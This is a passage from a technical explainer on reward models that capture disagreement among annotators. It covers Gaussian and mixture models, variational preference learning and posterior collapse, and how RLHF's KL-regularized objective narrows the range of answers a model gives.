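These are two equations with two unknowns. If z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, the solution is

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s · z₁.

With thresholds of −1 and 1, if 84% of judgments put an answer above the lower threshold and 31% put it above the upper one, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −0.5, which gives s = 1.33 and r = 0.33. If the shares are 60% and 50%, only 10% of judgments fall between the thresholds, and s rises to 7.9. The proof depends on the bell curve, because two shares would not be enough to determine a distribution with a more flexible shape.

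The training loss combines the two kinds of data:

loss = soft-label loss on comparisons + 0.1 × loss on quality labels.

A quality label puts an answer in one of three classes: below both thresholds, between them, or above both. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to that class. In simulations where each label came from a random draw from the answer's true distribution, the method recovered the averages and standard deviations of those distributions.

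### Where the quality labels come from

Real preference data seldom includes such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them automatically. One set came from Skywork, an existing reward model. For two other sets, the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated each answer on six qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

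The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models with one billion parameters. The column headed "Gaussian" is the mean-and-variance model without quality labels.

| Training data | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Bradley–Terry, majority | Gaussian | Skywork labels | V4-Pro labels | V4-Flash labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
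| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Skywork's labels gave the best or tied for the best result on every dataset, but the gain was large only on MultiPref. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the best model with quality labels beat the best one without them by 0 to 1.2 points. Larger models also benefited. For example, with MultiPref, the score of an eight-billion-parameter model on RewardBench rose from 78.3% to 83.1%.

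These gains may have little to do with variance. Skywork itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so training on its labels transfers some of what a much better reward model has learned. A Bradley–Terry model with the same labels as extra training data would show how much of the gain comes from this transfer, but Fang and colleagues report no such control. RewardBench also has one correct choice per pair, so it can't test whether the predicted spread matches human disagreement. Some of the training data doesn't come from humans, since the ten "annotators" in PersonalLLM are reward models. The team also discarded pairs with an exactly even vote from all four datasets, and these include the most contested pairs.

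The theorem assumes that the comparisons and the quality labels come from the same distribution of scores. If many people labeled each answer, s would describe the spread of their opinions. But Skywork gives each answer a single fixed score. Suppose half of all people love an answer and half hate it, and Skywork's score falls between the thresholds. The label is then always "middling", and the quality loss is lowest when s is small and nearly all predicted judgments lie between the thresholds, even though no person's judgment does. The comparisons may favor a larger s, so the final s partly measures human disagreement and partly measures how hard it is to predict Skywork's label from the text.

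A modest amount of human labeling could fix this. Fang and colleagues found that using half of the quality labels gave nearly the same accuracy as using all of them, so a developer might need several people's labels for only part of the data.

### Distributions with other shapes

A bell curve can't represent two opposed groups of annotators, and several newer models don't use one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a language model's own probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as a distribution over scores. It argues that this distribution can capture conflicting judgments because it can have several peaks.

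A reward model that can represent two camps may still fail to find them. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. The model could give B a score of 5 with certainty and give A a 9 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4, which makes A the divisive answer. It could also give A a score of 5 with certainty and give B a 9 with probability 0.4 and a 1 with probability 0.6, which makes B the divisive answer. Both predict a 60% vote for A, so the vote share alone can't show which answer is divisive.

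The experiments measure accuracy and calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The average calibration error fell from 26.7% for the underlying language model to 10.6% after training on preferences, and to 5.2% after further training with labels of good, normal or bad quality. But each answer had only one correct quality label, so these results provide little evidence about whether the predicted distribution matches the judgments of a divided public.

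Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, compared predictions with repeated human ratings. Their model turns random noise into a score in ten steps. Running it 32 times gives 32 scores, which together form the predicted distribution. The model does not restrict the distribution's shape.

HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 4 in this version. The predicted ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 points when the dataset's overall distribution was used as the prediction for every answer. For correctness, the figures were 0.85 and 1.02, although the overall distribution was slightly closer to the human ratings by two other measures of distance.

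The model also produced separate peaks more often when people disagreed. It did so for 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5% of those with a wider range, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. More than a third of the answers that people rated alike still got several peaks. But each answer had only three to five ratings, and a larger group might have disagreed about some of these answers.

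### Two wordings, one opinion

Even an accurate distribution for each answer doesn't show whether people disagree about the advice or its wording. For example, answer A, which says to tell the friend, and its gentler rewording A′ could both have a standard deviation of 2, with A's average 0.2 higher.

Most of these models draw the two scores independently, as if different people had judged A and A′. But someone who believes in candor will probably score both highly, and someone who believes in staying out of it will score both low. If ρ is the correlation between one person's two scores, the formula becomes

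P(A preferred to A′) = Φ( (r(A) − r(A′)) / √(s(A)² + s(A′)² − 2ρ · s(A) · s(A′)) ).

If each score is the sum of a person's view of the advice and a separate reaction to the wording, the variance of 4 divides between the two, and ρ is the share that comes from the advice. The following numbers are calculated from the formula using assumed correlations.

| Correlation ρ | Variance from the advice | Variance from the wording | Predicted share preferring A |
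| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 3.96 | 0.04 | 76% |

In the first row, people disagree only about wording, and in the last almost entirely about advice. The reward model's output for A is the same in every row. (The wording column would also include any response noise that differs between the two judgments.)

The assumption of independence can also distort training. If 76% of people do prefer A to A′, a model with independent draws can fit this result by making A's average 2 points higher than that of A′, instead of 0.2. Or it can keep the gap at 0.2 and reduce both standard deviations from 2 to 0.2. Comparisons between near-duplicates could thus lead the model to predict that people agree about the advice, when they are deeply divided over it and share only a mild preference for one wording.

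Zhang and colleagues allow for correlation between the two scores during training. They set the correlation, ρ, to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. This is a sensible approximation when similar answers produce ties. But if every annotator had a slight preference between A and A′, there would be no ties and ρ would be zero, however closely the two scores moved together. The trained model also predicts only averages and variances, so it can't be used to estimate the correlation for new answers.

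Collecting more pairwise votes would not determine how the rewards of different answers are correlated. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that with three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of average rewards and correlations produce the same pairwise votes. For example, if all the averages are equal, every pair splits 50/50 whatever the correlations are.

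They also prove that choices among three answers are enough to determine the correlations, assuming that scores follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose the scores of answers A, A′ and B have the same mean and variance. If the scores are independent, each answer is the favorite of a third of the people. If A and A′ are almost perfectly correlated and B is independent of both, B is the favorite of about half, and A and A′ get about a quarter each. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, because painting some of the buses another color should not make train travelers switch to the bus. For preference data, the result offers a way to find near-duplicates from people's choices without an embedding.

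### Ensembles that match the vote

Another way to represent correlated opinions is to train several complete reward models. Each one scores every answer, so a model that scores A highly can also score A′ highly. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such an ensemble *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that score an answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If annotators split 60/40 in favor of A over B, three of five equally weighted models would score A higher and two would score B higher.

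A small ensemble can closely approximate the share of annotators, p, who prefer one response to another. If each of k models copied one randomly chosen annotator, the squared error on a pair would average p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 models, the typical error would be at most ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

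In practice, they build the ensemble one model at a time. The first model learns from the soft labels, each later one learns from the remaining error, and the program adjusts the weights after each addition. They trained eight models on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In many cases, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model that picks one winner for every pair, and the gains leveled off at about six.

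A model that always picks one winner is a weak baseline because it in effect predicts a unanimous vote, so its squared error on a 60/40 pair is at least 0.16. A single Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% and have no error on that pair, so its probabilities would make a harder and more informative comparison.

Vote shares can't identify the real groups in a population, so Halpern and colleagues don't claim that the members of an ensemble correspond to them. Suppose half of the people rank the answers "tell them", "only if they ask", "keep quiet", and the other half rank them in reverse. The votes on every pair of answers split 50/50. They would split the same way if the two halves still had opposite rankings but "keep quiet" were everyone's middle choice. An ensemble could therefore match all the votes and still pick the wrong compromise.

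Calibration also represents each person's indecision as disagreement between people. If all 100 people waver and each picks A over B six times in ten, the calibrated ensemble still has three models that always score A higher and two that always score B higher. To avoid this, the reward model needs data on which votes came from the same person.

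## Reward models with a hidden variable for the person

Suppose an annotator picks the candid answer to the question about the friend's partner. The annotator could value candor, prefer short answers, or have clicked at random. If the same person then judges ten more pairs and picks the candid answer in nine of them, random clicking becomes an unlikely explanation, because it would produce at least nine candid picks only about 1% of the time. If the candid answers were often the longer ones, a preference for short answers can't explain the choices either.

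Linked votes also make a person's next choice easier to predict. Suppose 60% of people pick the candid answer nine times in ten, and the other 40% pick it one time in ten. Overall, 58% of votes are for candor, but someone who has voted for it once will do so again with a probability of 84%. If everyone instead chose candor with a probability of 58%, the first vote would not help predict the second. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous votes on a pair can't distinguish these two populations.

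A latent-variable reward model infers a description of a person, usually written z, from comparisons that person has already made. The score of a new answer depends on both the answer and z.

### Variational preference learning

The best-known method of this kind comes from Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. For language models, variational preference learning (VPL) works as follows:

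1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding.
2. A second network, the *encoder*, takes the embeddings of several pairs that one person has judged, along with the person's choices. It combines them into a mean and a standard deviation for each of the numbers that make up z.
3. The program draws a z from this distribution.
4. A third network takes z and the embedding of a new answer y, and returns a score r(y, z).

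The encoder produces a distribution over the hidden variable z because a few comparisons leave the person's preferences uncertain. Given z, the probability that this person prefers A to B is σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with z as an extra input to the reward function.

In the simplest case, the hidden variable z is a single number and the score is z times the answer's candor. If answer A has a candor of 1 and answer B has a candor of −1, a person with z = 1 picks A 88% of the time, and a person with z = −1 picks it 12% of the time. Poddar and colleagues' networks use up to 1,024 numbers for z, and nobody decides in advance what any of them means.

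Ideally, training would maximize the probability of the votes averaged over every possible z, but that average is too expensive to compute. VPL instead maximizes

average over people h of [ E log σ(r(preferred, z) − r(other, z)) − β · KL(q(z | D_h) ‖ p(z)) ].

Here D_h is the set of comparisons from person h, q(z | D_h) is the encoder's distribution over z for that person, and E is the average over z drawn from that distribution. The *prior* p(z) is the distribution assumed for someone who has not voted yet, typically a standard bell curve in every dimension.

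The first term rewards correct predictions of the person's choices. The encoder and the reward network train together, so the encoder learns to put into z whatever helps with those predictions. The second term is a penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the distribution for this person is from the prior. For one dimension with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

½ · (m² + s² − 1 − log s²).

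This is 0 when m = 0 and s = 1, and 0.82 when m = 1 and s = 0.5. The penalty discourages the encoder from describing someone precisely from little evidence.

The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, and the expression is the standard lower bound on the ideal objective when β is 1. In their language experiments, Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 on one dataset and to 0 on the other. Setting β to 0 removes the penalty, so the width of the distribution no longer reliably measures uncertainty about the person.

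### Users who always follow one rule

Poddar and colleagues simulated all their users. In one robot task, each user wanted a point to move through a maze to a particular goal and preferred positions closer to it. An ordinary reward model averaged the users' goals, and the policy trained on it went to the wrong place. Policies trained with VPL did nearly as well as one that knew the user's goal.

For these tasks, the learned scores were much larger for some values of z than for others, so the researchers replaced each score with the option's average probability of beating a sampled alternative, which is a Borda count for one person. Because each z has a single set of scores, near-duplicates in the sample can change how far apart the options are but not their order.

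The language experiments used two datasets. For *Pets*, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Both types of user liked birds best and rabbits least, but they ranked dogs and cats in opposite orders. *UltraFeedback-P* reuses an existing dataset in which answers have separate scores for several qualities. In the two-user version, one user always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. The four-user version added one who cared only about following instructions and one who cared only about truthfulness.

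The table shows accuracy for models based on GPT-2. The distributional model is the one by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

| Data | Bradley–Terry | Distributional | VPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets, cats against dogs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four users | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

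The 25-point gain with two users is measured against a 50% baseline that follows from how the team built the data. They removed every pair on which the two users agreed, so a single score that is right for one user is always wrong for the other. Real annotators agree on many pairs, so there is less to gain from knowing who the user is.

The encoder's task was also unusually easy. The comparisons used to describe each user came from a fixed pool of 100 pairs, or 16 with the larger Llama 2 model. Since the two users disagreed on every pair in the pool, one choice on a familiar pair was enough to identify the user. The encoder could have memorized which answer each user picked in those 16 pairs without learning anything general about honesty or helpfulness.

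Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on unreliable choices. With 25% of the choices reversed, VPL still beat the other methods. With 50% reversed, the choices carry no information about the user, and VPL did about as well as Bradley–Terry. On data from a single simulated user, the two methods scored 77.2% and 77.0%, so the hidden variable did not hurt performance when there was no disagreement between users. The researchers acknowledge that large, realistic datasets from diverse users did not yet exist.

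### Sorting people into a few types

A *mixture model* replaces the continuous z with a small number of types, each with its own reward. The usual way to fit one is *expectation–maximization* (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current rewards to calculate the probability that each person belongs to each type. The maximization step refits each type's reward, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to that type.

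Suppose four annotators each judge five pairs, each with a candid and a discreet answer. They choose the candid answer 5, 4, 1 and 1 times. A model without types would predict a 55% chance of a candid choice for everyone. EM starts with a guess, for example that a "candid" type chooses the candid answer 60% of the time, a "discreet" type chooses it 40% of the time, and the types are equally common.

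| Stage | Candid type's rate | Discreet type's rate | Chance that each annotator is the candid type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First guess | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.23, 0.23 |
| After one update | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.99, 0.92, 0.04, 0.04 |
| After many updates | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.00, 0.00 |

The first update also changes the shares of the two types, to 53% candid and 47% discreet. The third annotator made one candid choice and four discreet ones, which gives a weight of 0.53 · 0.754 · 0.246⁴ = 0.0015 for the candid type and 0.47 · 0.322 · 0.678⁴ = 0.032 for the discreet type. The chance that this annotator is the candid type is therefore 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.032), or about 0.04.

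The two types need different starting guesses. If both started at 50%, every annotator would be equally likely to belong to either type, and the types would remain identical after every update.

The example also depends on knowing which five votes came from the same person. Without names, the data are 11 candid votes out of 20, which a single type with a 55% rate explains equally well.

Varied comparisons can sometimes let a reward model separate annotators' preferences without knowing who cast each vote. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated one annotator who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. A model trained on their pooled votes learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. A model that assumed two types of annotator recovered both tastes from anonymous votes. This was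 possible because the votes covered many temperatures and the model assumed the right choice formula for each type. Under those conditions, different pairs of tastes predict different win rates across the comparisons.

The same approach failed in a larger experiment with simulated annotators who preferred either short or long sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues also note that their method needs the correct number of annotator types in advance, which developers seldom know.

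Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use EM to fit a separate reward for each group, then train a policy with a rule that protects the worst-off group. In their movie-review example, the majority wants positive reviews of any length, and the minority wants short reviews, positive or negative. A policy trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews but ignored the minority's preference for short ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of DPO, including one by Chidambaram and colleagues, that infer the groups and fit a policy to each without a reward model.

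The types of people that EM finds need not differ in their preferences. *Users as Annotators* (2025) applies EM to people who compare answers while using a chatbot, and separates them into attentive and casual users. The hidden variable here describes how much response noise a person produces, so a developer who gave casual users a separate model would be personalizing it to their inattention.

Developers can also group annotators by demographics, an approach that Halpern and colleagues discuss in their survey. The methods differ in what they need to know:

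| Method | What it needs to know about who voted | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | Nothing | Everyone shares one set of scores |
| Mixture fitted to anonymous votes | Nothing | A known number of types, and a known formula for how each type chooses |
| Mixture fitted to each person's votes | Which votes came from the same person | A known number of types |
| VPL | Which votes came from the same person | A few comparisons are enough to place a person |
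| Demographic groups | Each person's age, country or similar traits | People with the same traits want similar answers |

Linking votes requires only an arbitrary code for each annotator, so neither VPL nor a mixture fitted to each person's votes needs names or personal details. Both need some comparisons from a new user before they can adapt to that user.

### When the hidden variable stops mattering

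A VPL model can finish training without using z. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that this often happens on complex text. Researchers call it *posterior collapse* because the distribution inferred for each person (the posterior) becomes the same as the prior.

Kim and Kim give two likely reasons the reward network ignores z. Early in training, z is an unreliable summary of noisy choices, so the network learns to ignore it. The network also receives the full prompt and answer, which are enough to predict many choices without z. Once the scores no longer depend on z, any information in z only adds to the KL penalty, and training removes it.

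The penalty can make collapse the better solution even when people clearly disagree. If 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, a single reward has an average loss of 0.67 per vote. Perfect knowledge of the person would remove all of that loss, but one dimension of the hidden variable with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.82 when β is 1. This is a reason to keep β far below 1. Kim and Kim mostly used 0.000003. But a small β doesn't always prevent collapse. With two users in UltraFeedback-P, VPL collapsed at the smallest of the three values Kim and Kim tried and not at the middle one.

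The model can collapse without producing an error message. If r(A, z) is the same for every z, the training objective becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry objective. The loss still falls, the KL penalty goes to zero, and accuracy settles at the level of a normal reward model. On the 60/40 pair, the model scores A higher for everyone, including the 40% who always choose B. The developer can still enter each user's comparisons and get a supposedly personalized score, but it is the same for every user. By contrast, *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports two simulated robot tasks in which VPL's encoder began to output invalid numbers, which is easy to notice.

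### Swapping a person's choices

Kim and Kim test for collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's comparisons and running the encoder again. If z depends on the user's choices, it should change a great deal. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Pets, the means reversed sign, so a mean of (0.8, −0.3) would become roughly (−0.8, 0.3), while the standard deviations stayed about the same. With an 8-billion-parameter model that had collapsed, neither changed.

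They then turned this observation into a training loss. If μ and ℓ are the means and log-variances for the real user, and μ′ and ℓ′ those for the opposite user, the loss is

½ · (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½ · (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′)).

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, so the first part is 1 when the swap makes no difference and 0 when the two means point in opposite directions. The second part, with a weight η of 0.1, keeps the log-variances similar.

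The full method, swap-guided preference learning, has two further components. The first reshapes the bell curve for z into a more flexible distribution. It uses what changes under the swap to shift z and what stays the same to stretch it. The second lets z rescale and shift the embedding of the answer, which makes z harder to bypass.

The next table compares accuracy on UltraFeedback-P. A dimension of z is *active* if its mean varies noticeably across users.

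| Users and model size | Bradley–Terry | VPL | Swap-guided | Active dimensions, VPL | Active dimensions, swap-guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four users, 3 billion | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 82% |
| Four users, 8 billion | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 0% | 96% |
| Two users, 3 billion | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88% | 93% |
| Two users, 8 billion | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 91% | 97% |

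With four users, VPL collapsed at every β that Kim and Kim tried, and the new method gained four to five points. With two users, the gain was only about one point. These figures aren't comparable with Poddar and colleagues' results. Bradley–Terry reaches 62% with two users in this version of the data, instead of 50%, so the data apparently include pairs on which the users agree.

In the rows for two users, about 90% of VPL's dimensions were active, yet it predicted choices no better than Bradley–Terry. The means varied from user to user, but this variation didn't help predict what anyone preferred. A developer who checks only that z is active could therefore fail to notice that the model doesn't personalize.

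The mirror loss is not enough to prevent collapse. Used alone with the 8-billion-parameter model and four users, it left every dimension inactive and accuracy at 57.2%. This may be because a cosine depends on direction, not length, so tiny mirrored means satisfy the loss almost as well as large ones. The other two components together reached 62.1% without the mirror loss, nearly the same as the full method. The mirror loss mattered more with the 3-billion-parameter model, where removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

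Kim and Kim also reversed a quarter of the preferences in the four-user data. The full method was still 61.4% accurate, so it can tolerate some random response noise. The users were simulated too, and the added noise lacked the patterns that real annotators' habits produce.

### What z has learned

The swap test shows that z depends on a person's choices, but not what it records about them. If someone always picks the longer answer, the invented person with opposite choices always picks the shorter one. An encoder that measured only a preference for length would therefore pass the test perfectly.

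A z of that kind would still be useful, but not as a description of someone's values. If a user chose the candid answers in their comparisons, and most of those happened to be brief, a z that encodes only a preference for brevity would predict the choices well. It would then also give a high score to a brief answer that recommends silence.

In some evaluations, a model can succeed by learning a user's wording. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests several personalized reward models on product and business reviews. It labels as preferred the candidate review that shares more of its word sequence with the review the user actually wrote. VPL was the strongest of the methods that build a user's reward from shared components, but a z that stored the user's favorite phrases could do well on this task without any information about their opinions.

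**Rewording a person's comparisons** would help separate these possibilities. A researcher could keep the recorded choices, reword the answers in every pair so that style no longer follows message, and run the encoder again. For instance, the candid answers could be made long and the discreet ones short. If z encodes a belief in candor, it should hardly change. If it encodes a taste for brevity, it should shift toward a taste for length, because the chosen answers are now the longer ones.

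Rewording the pairs will inevitably move z somewhat, so the researcher needs to compare that movement with the distance between z's inferred from different comparisons by the same person, and with the distance between the z's of different people. The researcher should also check whether the predicted choices change, because z can move in directions that don't affect the reward. To test whether the person's own preferences change with the rewording, the researcher could ask them to judge the reworded pairs.

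Another check is to predict a person's choices on new topics. The encoder could infer z from someone's comparisons about friendship, and the reward model could use it to predict their choices about work or health. This rules out memorized pairs, but not a preference for longer or shorter answers, which carries over to any topic. The answers in each new pair should therefore be matched for length, format and tone. The predictions should also be better than those made with another person's z, or the gain might come from knowing what people generally prefer.

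Nobody appears to have published a rewording check on a latent-variable reward model, although the search for one was narrow. The nearest evidence comes from *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which adapted VPL to survey answers and added Kim and Kim's mirror loss. Its 32-number z comes from real people, including 5,652 American and British respondents to the World Values Survey. On questions the encoder had not seen answered, predictions were 8.7 points more accurate with a respondent's own z than with another respondent's.

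They also tested transfer between topics. In a separate survey of 858 Americans, they inferred z solely from 18 questions about abstract beliefs about the world. This improved predictions of the same people's opinions on medicine, science and risk by 2.0 points. The gain is small but unlikely to come from memorizing the wording of particular questions.

The team then used z to steer a language model's answers and examined the main direction in which the answers shifted. For the World Values Survey, that direction ran from secular to religious and traditional views and also tracked attitudes to immigration and science. British respondents had also filled in a questionnaire on moral values, which the encoder never received. Their scores for loyalty, authority and purity correlated with the main direction at 0.49.

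This is fairly good evidence that a hidden variable can record values when the input is about values, although a respondent's habit of agreeing with whatever the survey proposes could also carry over from one questionnaire to another. The evidence is weaker for chatbot data. A survey respondent chooses between a statement such as "religion is important in my life" and its negation, which barely differ in length or tone, so there is little style for z to pick up. Two chatbot answers usually differ in content, length and format at once, and training an encoder only to predict choices does not favor content over the other differences.

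## How training on these rewards narrows what a model says

Even a reward model that predicts votes perfectly can lead to a policy that gives almost everyone the same answer. *Mode collapse* is when a trained model concentrates on a few outputs although many would be acceptable. Suppose people ask a model a hundred times whether to tell a friend that they dislike the friend's partner. If the model says "tell them" every time in different words, it has lost distinct answers. It could instead lose variety in phrasing, by recommending speaking up in some replies and keeping quiet in others but using one stock sentence for each. Semantic entropy is low in the first case, even though the number of different words may hardly change after training.

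### The policy that training aims at

For a prompt x, the last step of RLHF tries to maximize

(average of r(x, y) over the policy's answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

- π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer y.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, usually the model before this step.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
- β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. (It has no connection with the β in VPL.)
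- KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers, and is zero when the two models are identical.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and inserting the result into the objective gives

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. The target of training is therefore π*, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. DPO has the same target but doesn't use a separate reward model.

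When 60 of 100 people prefer A to B, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the reference model gives A and B equal odds and β is 1, the odds of A become exp(0.405) = 1.5 to 1, so the policy outputs A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, a common choice for DPO, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the policy outputs A 98% of the time. The reward model correctly predicts a 60/40 vote in both cases, so the narrowing comes from the small β.

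Suppose the reference model has one way of saying A and three ways of saying B, and all four texts are equally likely. The table shows the optimal policy under the training objective.

| Case | A | B | B′ | B″ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| β = 1, same reward for all three versions of B | 33% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| β = 0.1, same reward for all three versions of B | 95% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
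| β = 0.1, B′ scores 0.1 higher than B, and B″ 0.3 higher | 71% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 25% |

In the second row, A gets only 33%, although 60% of people prefer it. The formula rewards each string separately and does not group the three that share a meaning. Training still multiplies the odds of "tell them" against "keep quiet" by 1.5, but those odds started at one to three. If the three versions of B had shared half of the starting probability, A would have ended at 60%.

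In the third row, the versions of B remain equally likely, but their combined share has dropped from 75% to 5%. Wu and colleagues' regularizer is meant to make a reward model score paraphrases alike. Such a model helps preserve different phrasings of the same answer, but not the variety of answers.

The last row shows the opposite problem. A difference of 0.3 between two wordings, which could easily be an error, gives B″ 84% of the probability left for B. It also raises the total for "keep quiet" from 5% to 29%. The more phrasings a meaning has, the more likely the reward model is to overrate one of them, so errors about wording can change which advice the policy gives.

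### A preference for the familiar

Annotators may reward an answer partly because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They connect it to research in psychology, which finds that people like things they have met often and tend to think that text is truer when it is easy to read. As a measure of familiarity they use the probability that a language model gives to a text before any training on preferences. Their reward is

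r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x),

where r_true is the answer's actual usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) In the formula for the best policy, exp(r/β) now contains the factor exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which equals π_ref^(α/β). Multiplying this by the π_ref already in the formula gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

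If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1 and training shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. For example, an exponent of 2 changes the probabilities of three equally useful answers from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%.

The exponent applies to each string, so it can also shift probability from a meaning with many phrasings to one with a single common phrasing. Suppose the reference model produces "tell them" in one stock phrase with probability 0.4, and "keep quiet" in six phrasings with probability 0.1 each. With an exponent of 2, the stock phrase has a weight of 0.16 and the six phrasings together have a weight of 0.06. The policy then produces "tell them" 73% of the time instead of 40%, although both pieces of advice are equally useful.

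Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more probable answer also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM-4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those comparisons did not control for correctness, and GPT-4 annotated one of the datasets.

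One of two equally correct answers may still be more complete or better organized. If a language model also assigns that answer a higher probability, a preference for its content would look like typicality bias. Pairs of strict paraphrases would separate the two, but HelpSteer wasn't built to contain them.

The estimate also can't be put directly into the exponent, because the regression used the *average* log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 200 tokens, 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. With β = 0.1, the exponent would be 1.03 instead of 6.7. The effect still isn't negligible, because an answer one standard deviation more typical than another would have its relative probability multiplied by 1.42¹⁰, or about 33. But the evidence supports a tilt toward familiar text more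 than the extreme sharpening the formula seems to predict.

The bias can reflect a real preference. If everyone really prefers the familiar joke, a reward model should score it higher. But annotators compare single answers, so their votes don't show whether they would enjoy hearing the same joke ten times.

### Counting words and counting meanings

Early evidence often mixed variety in wording with variety in meaning. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had Llama-2-7B complete the sentence "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, before and after alignment training. The aligned model's completions formed tight clusters, which Mohammadi interprets as a loss of semantic variety. But the task was to state facts about one person, and the paper's similarity score compares the words in each text, so the model may mostly have lost ways of saying the same thing.

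*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* measured both. The team trained two instruction-tuned Llama models on 10,000 user prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. An ordinary reward model supplied the rewards. A classifier trained on human labels then counted the different answers the models gave to *NoveltyBench* prompts.

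| Model | Different answers per prompt | Distinct four-word sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters, before | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| 8 billion parameters, after | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| 70 billion parameters, before | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| 70 billion parameters, after | 2.31 | 94.6% |

The smaller model lost three fifths of its distinct answers, while its variety of wording fell by about one point. In the larger model, wording became more varied as the number of distinct answers fell. A developer who tracked only word sequences would have missed the loss of answers in both models.

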